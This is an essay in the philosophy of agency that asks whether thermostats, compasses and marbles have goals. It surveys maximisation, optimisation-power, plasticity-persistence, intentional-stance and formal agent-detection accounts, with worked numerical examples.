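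Flint describes some optimising systems as retargetable, which means that a tiny physical change gives them a new target and leaves them just as robust. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change to a ball will make it roll to a different part of the valley. A modern electronic thermostat is like the robot, because it keeps its set point in memory. A compass is more like the ball, because changing where the needle comes to rest requires changing the surrounding field or remagnetising the needle. The old Honeywell thermostat is somewhere in between, since turning its dial is a small movement but not a microscopic one.

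### A maximand simpler than the behaviour

The trivial maximand is also weak because it contains the entire behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose someone records once a minute whether a heater is on or off. A day's record has 1,440 entries, and a function that assigns 1 to exactly that record has to include all of them. It doesn't predict what the heater will do the next day. By contrast, −(T − 20)² fits in half a line and applies in any weather the heater can cope with.

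Fernandez's defence of maximisation is roughly that, although every object maximises something, the useful question is whether it is a good idea to model the object as a maximiser. If it is, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. Some researchers have turned this kind of question into a probabilistic test of agency.

Requiring the maximised function to be simple rules out the twitching robot, whose random movements have no short summary. But we also have to compare the function with a plain description of the mechanism. For the thermostat, that description is "on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C", which is just as short. It predicts when the switch will move, even after someone has replaced the furnace with a cooling unit or the heater has died.

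A compass needle maximises mB cos θ, where θ is its angle from north. The derivative of this function with respect to θ is −mB sin θ, which is the torque on the needle. The minus sign shows that the torque pulls the needle back towards north. The maximand and the law of motion express the same fact, so choosing the maximand cannot reveal a goal that is missing from the law.

Filan is uneasy about using simplicity as the test, even though it would exclude his bottle cap. A system might fall short of the best result in complicated ways that anyone with its source code could predict, and he thinks it should still count as an optimiser. He is right to worry, because if a person stopped having goals as soon as a neuroscientist could predict her movements, whether she had goals would depend on what other people knew.

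### How improbable is the result?

A different way to separate serious maximisers from trivial ones is to measure how much they achieve. As Flint describes it, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* treats optimisation as producing a result that an agent ranks highly and that would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. The measure is in bits:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

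Each extra bit means the system has hit a target half as large. A compass needle within 1 degree of north lies in a range of 2 degrees out of 360, which is one part in 180, or about 7.5 bits. When it is 5 °C outside, the heater could leave the room anywhere between 5 °C and 35 °C, a range of 30 degrees. Keeping it within a 1-degree band comes to about 4.9 bits. The table also includes a less accurate needle and a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl.

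| System | What counts as success | Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass needle | within 1° of north | 360° | 7.5 |
| Compass needle | within 10° of north | 360° | 4.2 |
| Heated room | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 5 to 35 °C | 4.9 |
| Marble | within 1 mm of the lowest point | a bowl 20 cm across | 13.3 |

These scores do not match what people mean by a goal. The marble scores highest by a wide margin, and the compass scores higher than the heating system, although only the heating system has a stored target and a source of energy to reach it. The compass's lead also depends on how much error one allows, since a needle that is only within 10 degrees of north scores lower than the heating system.

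The calculation also treated every angle and every temperature as equally likely beforehand, which is a questionable way to estimate what would happen spontaneously. A needle left alone in the Earth's field almost always ends up pointing north, so it should score close to zero. An unheated room on a 5 °C day almost never ends up at 20 °C, so the heating system should score far more than 4.9 bits. This ranks the two devices more intuitively, but only because the field now counts as part of the background while the heater counts as part of the device. If we estimated the needle's spontaneous behaviour without the field, it would score 7.5 bits again.

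Yudkowsky's definition starts with an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, and measures how far the world has moved in the direction the agent prefers. It was not meant to show whether a compass has preferences. To score a compass, someone has to decide that north is the best direction, and nothing in the calculation justifies that choice.

### Cheap goals

The best defence of the maximisation criterion is to accept most of these results and deny that they count against it. Having a goal may be a matter of degree, like having weight. A feather has weight, and nobody thinks this makes the concept empty. A compass could likewise have a goal to a very slight degree, a heating system to a somewhat greater degree and a woodpecker to a much greater one. Simple goals would require very little, so it would be no surprise to find them everywhere.

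Flint's treatment of the valley supports this view. He adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but a capable robot can lift it over. The target is the same in both cases, but the system with the robot can withstand many more kinds of interference. Flint therefore treats optimising as a matter of degree. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and dedicated to staying on its bottle. It maximises the same thing as a normal cap, which anyone can unscrew, but nobody could get it off.

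Ranking systems by the obstacles they can overcome gives more sensible results than counting bits. A compass recovers from a push but not from sand in its pivot. A heating system copes with open windows and changing weather, but not with a broken heater. A woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree can try another. The ranking is rough because nobody has said how to weigh one kind of obstacle against another. For example, a marble in a very deep bowl can recover from much harder pushes than a woodpecker can. Still, people seem to make this sort of judgement when they say an animal is really pursuing a goal.

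The problem with this defence is that it distinguishes the woodpecker from the compass by the range of obstacles each can overcome. Maximisation, which they share with the rock, no longer helps to tell them apart. It is also not obvious that the woodpecker merely has more of what the compass has. Dovetail describes agents as "trying" to bring about changes, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. On that view, the ball makes no effort to reach the bottom, rather than a very small one.

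The function a device maximises is also the wrong goal for explaining its failures. A compass next to a loudspeaker magnet settles along the combined field of the magnet and the Earth, where its magnetic energy is lowest, so it achieves that goal as completely as it would on the open sea. A sailor who follows it onto the rocks will still say the compass was wrong because it did not point north, even though pointing north was never the function the needle maximised.

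## What separates a thermostat from a marble settling in a bowl?

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goals by how a system reaches its end state, not just by whether it does. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, names Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who hoped to replace words like "goal" and "purpose" with neutral terms. Their account relies on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which correspond roughly to Flint's two requirements.

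A system has plasticity if it can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj takes this concept from a 1947 paper by Braithwaite. A system has persistence if it continues towards that state despite disturbances, within limits. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) illustrate both with a bacterium swimming towards higher concentrations of food. It can start from anywhere the food has spread to, and it gets back on course after drifting off, whereas a thrown ball deflected by a gust of wind never returns to its original path.

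Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In the simplified version Bedau retells, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink, the kidneys remove more and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, the reverse happens. A heated house also has both features.

Nagel preferred this account to two rivals he discussed in his 1977 lectures, *Teleology Revisited*. One modelled all goals on human intentions, and Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agrees with Nagel that this is hard to apply to plants and protozoa. The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the other, which based goals on an internal program, such as an organism's DNA. Nagel replied that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without inspecting any program. He also denied that having a program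 was enough to make behaviour goal-directed. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, his counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which lacks persistence. If a doctor taps the knee and holds the leg down, no other movement replaces the kick.

But a marble in a bowl also has them, as do Flint's ball in a valley, a pendulum slowed by friction, and the compass needle that Taylor used against the cyberneticists. Bedau calls all of these equilibrium systems, which return to a resting state or a steady cycle after a disturbance. The blood is an equilibrium system too, so the task is to find what it has that the marble lacks. Tugby (2024) suggests that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed, but few people would say this of a marble.

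Nagel wrote that if every equilibrium system had a goal, the term would apply to nearly all processes and would no longer distinguish anything. One could instead say that such a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because it would mean that nothing had goals before there were people, and that undiscovered animals have none now. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

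### Nagel's repair

Nagel's own solution was to require the variables that control a system to be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A compass needle seems to fail this test because, as long as the field and the needle's magnetism stay the same, each angle from north allows only one value for the torque.

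Watt's governor differs from the marble. If someone disconnects it from the steam engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. No law of nature connects the two quantities, and they vary together only because someone has joined the machines. Similarly, if someone cuts a thermostat's wires, the furnace can be on in a hot room or off in a cold one.

This solution makes goals depend on what counts as a law of nature. Nagel accepted that if the relation between the governor and the engine's speed were a law of nature, the system would no longer count as goal-directed. He also conceded that people before Newton might well have considered a pendulum's behaviour goal-directed. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalls that earlier thinkers saw falling bodies and rising smoke this way, and wonders whether the distinction has any objective basis.

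Babcock (2023) uses a thought experiment in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* to show what is wrong with Nagel's view. If biologists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes search for food, the microbes would still behave exactly as before, so it is hard to see why the discovery should deprive them of a goal. Nagel could answer that the law would show they never had one. But then nobody today could be sure that a woodpecker has goals, since someone might discover a similar law about woodpeckers.

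### Bedau's six versions

Bedau raises a different problem, which is that Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. He tries six versions of the condition, several of them based on Nagel's own remarks:

1. *At least two independent variables must govern the system.* This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Nor does it exclude a pendulum hanging from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as changes in air pressure let the balloon rise. Most real pendulums pass for similar reasons, and none of this gives them a goal.
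2. *At least two independent restoring forces must govern it.* Gravity is the only restoring force on the rubber-band and balloon pendulums, while the blood has both kidneys and muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet also has two, gravity and magnetism.
3. *The restoring forces must also be coordinated.* Gravity and the magnet do not work together, so the magnetic pendulum fails. Unfortunately, so does the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water and not to each other.
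4. *The forces that deflect the system must be independent of those that restore it.* All the pendulums fail, as they should, but the blood fails too. It stays at 90 per cent precisely because the response matches the disturbance.
5. *They must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about.* Nagel adopted this version after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, and he used the governor to explain it. Bedau replies by shattering the bowl. The marble no longer returns after a push, which shows that the balance depended on the bowl's structure just as the engine's depended on the governor. The marble therefore passes.
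6. *The causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct.* This excludes the marble and includes a guided missile. Bedau responds with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. The connection is now very indirect, but the device still has no goal.

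These counterexamples rely on the intuition that a pendulum has no goal and that adding parts doesn't give it one. Nagel shared this intuition, but someone who doubts it won't find the counterexamples decisive.

The conditions give these results for the heating system and the compass:

| Condition | Heating system | Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | Passes: the weather and the set point vary separately | Passes: the local field and the needle's magnetism vary separately |
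| Two independent restoring forces | Fails if only the furnace counts | Fails: only the field restores it |
| Coordinated restoring forces | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | Fails: the heater runs longer when the house loses more heat | Fails: the torque depends on how far the needle has turned |
| Independent apart from the system's own balance | Passes: cutting the wires ends the balance | Passes: demagnetising the needle ends the balance |
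| Connection not simple and direct | Passes: it runs through a sensor, a switch and a furnace | Fails: the field acts on the needle itself |

Only the last condition clearly separates the two devices, and it does so for the wrong reason. Suppose a strip of two bonded metals covers a greenhouse vent and bends to uncover it as the air warms. The strip regulates the temperature in a single step, without a switch or a motor. If a household thermostat has a goal, the case for saying the strip has one is about as strong, and much stronger than the case for Bedau's pendulum with the waterfall.

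Requiring two restoring forces also gives odd results. A house with a furnace would meet the requirement only once it had an air conditioner too, because the furnace adds heat and the air conditioner removes it. It would be strange if installing the air conditioner gave the house its first goal.

Nagel's revised condition may still point to something real. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats the room when the room is hot, the temperature moves away from 20 °C. A compass needle magnetised backwards still comes to rest, but with its painted tip pointing south. Of the two, only the heating system needs the right connections to settle at all. But a marble rolls off an upturned bowl, so this test would put the marble in the same class as the thermostat.

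### Value for someone

Bedau concludes that no condition about forces or complexity distinguishes the marble from systems that have goals. He argues that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anyone or anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, a mammal benefits from keeping a steady body temperature, and a steam engine's users benefit from its governor.

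Bedau tests this by giving the marble a beneficiary without changing how it moves. In one example, the marble and bowl form part of an animal's organ of balance. In another, people place the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to see how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble has a role in a larger system that has a goal. Bedau argues that the larger system's extra complexity does not explain the change, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

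Bedau uses "good for" to mean serving a thing's interests, which do not depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant because the plant can flourish or do badly regardless of what people think of it. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but it has no interests.

A compass is an instrument in the same sense as Bedau's marble. He describes the marble instrument as part of a goal-directed system that consists of the people using it, which suggests that the goal belongs to them. A sailor wants to hold a course, and the compass helps her do it. If being useful gave the needle a goal, it would get a different one whenever a student used it to trace the field around a magnet, even though the needle itself hadn't changed. It makes more sense to say that the compass serves its users' goals and has none of its own.

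The same reasoning applies to the thermostat, which keeps the people in the house warm but has no welfare of its own. Bedau's diagnosis therefore distinguishes the thermostat from a marble that nobody is using, but not from a compass or a marble that someone is using as an instrument.

Useless and harmful goals are harder for the diagnosis to explain. If a family moves out and leaves the heating on, nobody benefits from the warm rooms, but the system still holds them at 20 °C. A homing torpedo that turns round and chases the ship that fired it endangers its users, but it is still homing in on a ship. Bedau allows for such cases in a footnote, where he says a system need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. The builders of the heating and the torpedo did intend them to be useful.

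The footnote creates a new difficulty, because people can believe that almost anything is valuable. A superstitious man might think his marble brings good luck each time it returns to the bottom of its bowl. Bedau need not say that this marble has a goal, since he offers value only as a necessary condition for having one. But then something else must distinguish the lucky marble from the thermostat.

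The appeal to value has an advantage over accounts that base goals on self-maintenance, the way an organism keeps itself going. Babcock reports the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that a panic disorder also helps keep itself going, so those accounts would have to say it has a function. Bedau can deny that it has one because the disorder does its sufferer no good.

Perry thought that mechanisms like the thermostat might arise in nature without a designer. Suppose a gas flame and a strip of metal happened to keep an uninhabited cave at 20 °C. Nobody intended this and nothing benefits from it, so Bedau would have to class the cave with the marble. He may be right that neither has a goal. But the cave still regulates its temperature exactly as the house does, and it seems to differ from the marble in a way that has nothing to do with value.

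### Letting the marble in

McShea and Babcock's field theory counts the marble as goal-directed. On this view, a goal-directed thing moves inside a much larger structure, a field, that guides it. For example, the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo, and a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to correct its course as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. Because the field is present wherever the thing wanders, the field can guide it from any starting point and redirect it after a disturbance.

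Gravity guides the marble. Babcock concludes that the marble is goal-directed, but only "barely". A falling rock is even less goal-directed, since it can hardly leave its path, while a bacterium looking for food is much more so. The concept could therefore still distinguish degrees of goal-directedness, which answers Nagel's complaint that it would no longer distinguish anything. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea propose ways to measure persistence and plasticity, and postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions.

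Field theory suits the compass better than the thermostat. The needle sits in a magnetic field, but nothing in the air of a room draws the temperature towards 20 °C. A defender of the theory would have to treat the whole house, including its heating, as the structure that guides the temperature. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that goal-directedness arises when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by a field. This gives a reason to rank the needle low, since it can only turn on its pivot. But a marble in a very deep bowl would still rank too high.

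In *Living systems are targeted*, Garcia-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which merely follow the general tendency towards greater entropy, or disorder, from "targeted" processes, which use such tendencies to stay away from equilibrium, as living things do.

The marble and the compass are both terminal in this sense, and once at rest they need no more energy to stay where they are. But when it is 5 °C outside, the furnace has to keep burning fuel to hold the room at 20 °C. With the earlier example's time constant of 5 hours, the room would fall to about 10.5 °C within 5 hours of the furnace going out. Whether a system needs energy to hold its state separates the heating system from the marble better than any of the six conditions, and this test also applies to the cave.

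Using energy is not enough, however, because a hurricane also stays away from equilibrium as long as warm, moist air feeds it. Unlike the hurricane, the heating system varies its fuel use to hold a particular temperature, but it still isn't "targeted" in Garcia-Valdecasas's sense. He says living systems generate their own sources of guidance and use energy to prevent their own decay. A thermostat gets its set point from whoever turns the dial, and the heating system does nothing to keep its own parts from wearing out.

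### The empty mouse hole

The marble shows that plasticity and persistence are not sufficient for having a goal. Another objection suggests that they may not be necessary either, at least if a goal is an end state that a system tends to reach. The account does not require perfect success, and Bedau notes that a system may swing around its goal or approach it gradually. This helps the account cover the governor, whose feedback loop cannot hold a system at a precise set point, according to *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*.

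But some goals are impossible to reach. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing target in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). The standard example is a cat crouching in front of an empty mouse hole. Like the woodpecker drilling into a tree without grubs, the cat will never get what it is after, so its goal cannot be the end state that its behaviour brings about.

One reply is that plasticity and persistence are capacities that a system can have without using. If a mouse appeared, the cat would pounce, and if the mouse dodged, the cat would chase it. But if someone put down a saucer of cream, the cat would also walk to it from anywhere in the room. If these capacities are all that matter, the cat is waiting for cream as much as for a mouse. We need a further reason to say that the mouse explains why the cat is crouching at the hole.

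The psychologist Jonathan Hill and his co-authors offer a possible reason in recent work quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes. They argue that "markers" for goals, and not the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. The cat's marker might be the smell of mice, which can linger after the mice have gone. Cream had no part in bringing the cat to the hole. This answer is promising, but it doesn't explain what makes the smell a marker for mice in particular.

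The thermostat has something like a marker in the metal coil that operates its switch. If the heater is dead, the coil stays in its cold position. In this respect the thermostat resembles the cat at the empty hole. The compass has nothing similar, because no part of the needle represents north.

The thermostat resembles the cat only to a limited extent. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a goal-directed system to start an action in relation to its goal, adjust it along the way and end it appropriately, which can mean recognising success or giving up. The cat will eventually leave the hole and may go hunting in the garden. The thermostat starts and stops the heating at the right temperatures, but it has no other way to warm the room and never gives up on a broken heater.

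When the heater is broken, the thermostat's goal is also harder to identify. In a house that has cooled to 10 °C, the switch would be closed whether the set point was 15 °C, 20 °C or 25 °C. To find the set point, someone has to look at the dial or know how the thermostat behaved when the heater worked.

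## Is the goal in the device or in an observer's description of it?

Someone who reads a target of 20 °C off a thermostat's dial in a cold house relies on what they know about dials. The metal coil inside the thermostat would bend the same way if nobody had ever thought of its position as a target. Perhaps the thermostat has a goal only in the sense that people find it convenient to describe it as having one. Several writers have defended some version of this view, and others have tried to make it measurable.

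### Three beliefs and one goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, as long as people do so conservatively. One of his examples was an ordinary thermostat with two thresholds, each a degree from the set point. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no opinions about whether the heat is on, the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

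McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* calls ascribing a mental quality to a machine legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He admitted defending it partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

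The vocabulary was of some use when the heating in his own house went wrong. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Distinguishing a false belief from a failed attempt helps locate the fault, since the first would suggest a bad sensor and the second a problem further along the pipes.

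McCarthy also needed a way to avoid ascribing beliefs to everything. He proposed judging a set of ascribed beliefs as a whole. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change in response to what the machine observes, and make its behaviour look sensible given its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A stone that lies still therefore gets no beliefs, because it does nothing that a belief could help explain. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs either, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to say what a car believes.

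These conditions do not clearly exclude a compass needle, which does move. Someone could say that a needle at rest believes it is pointing north, and that a needle pushed aside believes it isn't. But McCarthy also talked about a thermostat's beliefs because, across all possible thermostats, they vary less than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. A mercury switch and a microchip can both "believe" that a room is too cold. Magnetic needles all turn by the same law, so a belief about north would not summarise a similar variety of mechanisms.

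The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought that people speak metaphorically when they say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and that such examples prove nothing. In his view, we find it natural to describe our tools in the words we use for ourselves because they are extensions of our purposes.

Searle mainly argued against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with one another. People outside might take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he would not understand a word. He also argued that a theory of the mind must distinguish minds from other things by something intrinsic to them. If the difference depended only on the observer, people could treat hurricanes as mental and each other as non-mental. He then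 quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats, which he said implied that a hunk of metal on the wall has beliefs in exactly the same sense as his readers' spouses and children do.

McCarthy had not gone quite that far. He denied that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", and he preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of ascribing a whole mind. But his own standard gives Searle grounds to object, since it makes ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain, whereas if we hear the same about a thermostat, we learn little more than the position of its switch.

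On Searle's view, neither the thermostat nor the compass has a goal, and talk of what the needle is trying to do reflects the purposes of the people who use it. The philosopher Fred Dretske, however, held that a compass is about magnetic north in a very thin sense, as Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* explains, because of a causal link between magnetic north and the needle. That link exists whether or not anyone uses the compass. But a device can indicate something without pursuing it, as an ordinary thermometer does when it shows the temperature of a room without changing it.

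### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to show that belief is objective even though only someone who adopts a certain strategy can detect it. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do:

- From the *physical stance*, one works from its material and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.
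- From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of people and most mammals. It also works on clams, which we can expect to stay shut until they believe the danger has passed, and even on a thermostat, which we can expect to turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. In Dennett's view, a believer is just a system about whose behaviour this strategy yields many reliable predictions.

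Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that this strategy also works on a lectern. The lectern in his lecture room might believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no new predictive power. We already knew it wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit, much as with the rock and its trivial maximand.

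The intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals, is slightly more useful for predicting a compass than a lectern. A child who hears that the needle "wants" to point north can predict where it will settle after a flick. But the child will not expect it to swing past north several times, because something that wanted to point north would slow down in time to stop there. Someone who knows the formula for the torque can predict both the resting place and the swings, so the intentional stance adds nothing to the physics.

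An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to understand a thermostat either, and this troubled Dennett. He thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answered that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. The AI researcher Rich Sutton took a more relaxed view in 2016. In Matuschak's summary, *Rich Sutton*, whether a system has a goal depends on its relationship to an observer. A resident understands a thermostat best by its goal, while a technician who is repairing it needs to think about its mechanism.

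### What the thermostat's states are about

Dennett agreed that a simple thermostat can't strictly believe "the room is too cold", because it has no concept of a room or of heat. A more careful description would leave blanks in its beliefs, as in "the A is too F" and "to make it less F, do K". The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank if an engineer connected it to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. The unit's states are about this room's temperature only because someone has connected it to this sensor and this boiler.

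Suppose the engineer now adds other ways of finding out the temperature. She gives the unit an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. She also gives it some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Then she adds more ways of acting, so that it can choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the house for draughts.

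Each addition rules out other jobs that the same unit could have done. A bare switching unit would work just as well in a water tank, but a unit that detects shivering people and orders fuel would make no sense there. As the connections multiply, fewer readings of A, F and K fit all of them, until only one is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He sees an enormous difference of degree between the simple thermostat and a human being, with no magic moment along the way.

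If someone moved such a system, for example into a train, it would also detect that its surroundings had changed and go into a different state. The simple thermostat would go on switching, because nothing in it depends on whether it is regulating temperature, speed or water.

A compass needle is an awkward case for Dennett's argument. It responds only to magnetic fields, so no one can connect it to a float or a speedometer, and in one way its state is more specific than the thermostat's. But it is specific only because it has one input and one response. It also lines up with a loudspeaker magnet as readily as with the Earth, so its state is at best about the field around it and not about north in particular. The argument requires a system whose many connections jointly favour one reading, which the needle lacks.

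The argument is more convincing about belief than about desire. An automatic weather station may have dozens of sensors, and its readings may have only one sensible interpretation, but it doesn't pursue anything. Extra sensors explain why a state is about heat rather than water, but only extra ways of acting could make that state part of a goal.

### A rule or a goal?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They set the design stance aside and compared two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives a system's output for each input. An agent description is a function, together with the assumption that the system usually chooses the action that best serves that function.

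An observer who starts with no preference gives each kind of description a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour, is then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the behaviour the observer saw, calculated as a weighted average over the agent descriptions. D is the same average over the device descriptions. In one version of the theory, a description that takes L bits to write down has a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight.

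Suppose that one rule and one goal both predict a system's behaviour perfectly, and that no other descriptions are considered. If each takes 50 bits to describe, the odds that the system is an agent are even. If the goal takes only 40 bits and the rule still takes 50, the odds in favour of an agent are 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because neither way of describing it has much of an advantage. "If the temperature is below the set point, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the set point". A falling stone is clearly a device. Anyone who says that it wants to reach the ground also has to explain why it follows a parabola, and it is simpler to use Newton's laws directly. Similarly, anyone who says that a compass needle wants to point north also has to explain why it swings past north.

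The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is at the other extreme. It plays well by responding only to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a rule would mostly mean listing an immense set of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues therefore think a system that only reacts can still be a strong candidate for an agent.

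They demonstrated the method in a simulated grid, in which a triangle moved up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell in front of it. As an agent, it could have any one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The experimenters chose the paths, and the programme then calculated how well each kind of description accounted for them. Their results correspond to these odds:

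| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The roundabout path to the blue balloon counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta one, because the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighed the wasted steps. The last row is less informative than it looks, because the calculation assumes that one of the two kinds of description fits every system, and neither predicted the random moves well.

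The results also depend on which goals the observer allows. On one path, the triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description won easily if it allowed for an occasional change of goal, but lost to the device description if it didn't. On another path, the triangle followed the walls and turned whenever it faced one. The device description won that comparison, but "avoid the walls" was not among the four goals, so the triangle could not have been classed as an agent avoiding them.

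Whether the goal or the rule is the shorter description of a thermostat also depends on the language used. A language with a short word for "keep close to" will make the goal shorter, while one designed for circuit diagrams will make the rule shorter. A difference of a few bits matters little when a system is very complicated, but it could decide between two descriptions as short as the thermostat's. More observation of normal heating wouldn't help, because both descriptions predict the same switching. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

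### Changing what the actions do

An experimenter can test whether a thermostat pursues a temperature or only follows a switching rule by replacing the furnace with a cooling unit. *Discovering Agents* uses this kind of change to decide what counts as an agent. A finished thermostat fails the test because it would keep its old rule and turn on the cooling unit when the room was cold. Only its designer would respond to the new effects of switching. This gives a precise meaning to the complaint that a thermostat's goal is not its own.

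People who use causal models to study the safety of machine-learning systems often assume which part of a system is the agent. Kenton and his co-authors wanted a method for finding agents instead, and their definition leads to an algorithm that searches for them in experimental data. An observer still has to decide where the system ends and whether to include its designer. After that, the result depends on what the system would do, not on how convenient she finds it to talk about goals.

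A compass needle fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If reaching north set off an alarm, the needle would still turn north, though the maker of the compass might change the design. Unlike the needle, a woodpecker would presumably stop drilling if drilling never produced any grubs.

This test can give a different answer from the comparison of descriptions. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, a trained AlphaGo network would still play for more. It fails the test unless the training that produced it counts as part of the system, yet Orseau and colleagues would regard it as an agent. A device can also pass the test only in part. Some heating controllers measure how quickly a house warms up and start earlier if the boiler is weak. They adapt to a change in the boiler's strength but not to a cooling unit connected to the same wires.

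### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. The easier it is to predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is optimising a particular function, the more goal-directed the system is towards that function. The paper calls this maximum-entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means randomness. For any given level of success, the prediction uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the only assumption about the system is how well it does.

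Take a thermostat that has to choose between on and off once every half-hour, in a room where one of the two is always the better choice for staying near 20 °C. A guess that ignores the goal gives each action a probability of ½. If a prediction based on the goal gives probability p to the action that the thermostat takes, the score for that choice is

log₂ (p / ½).

A thermostat that always chooses correctly is perfectly predictable from its goal, so p is 1 and the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit per choice. If it flips a coin, the goal gives no help and the best available prediction is still ½, for a score of 0. A thermostat that is right nine times out of ten comes in between. The best prediction gives 0.9 to the correct action and 0.1 to the other, and the average score is

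0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

| Correct choices | Score per choice |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

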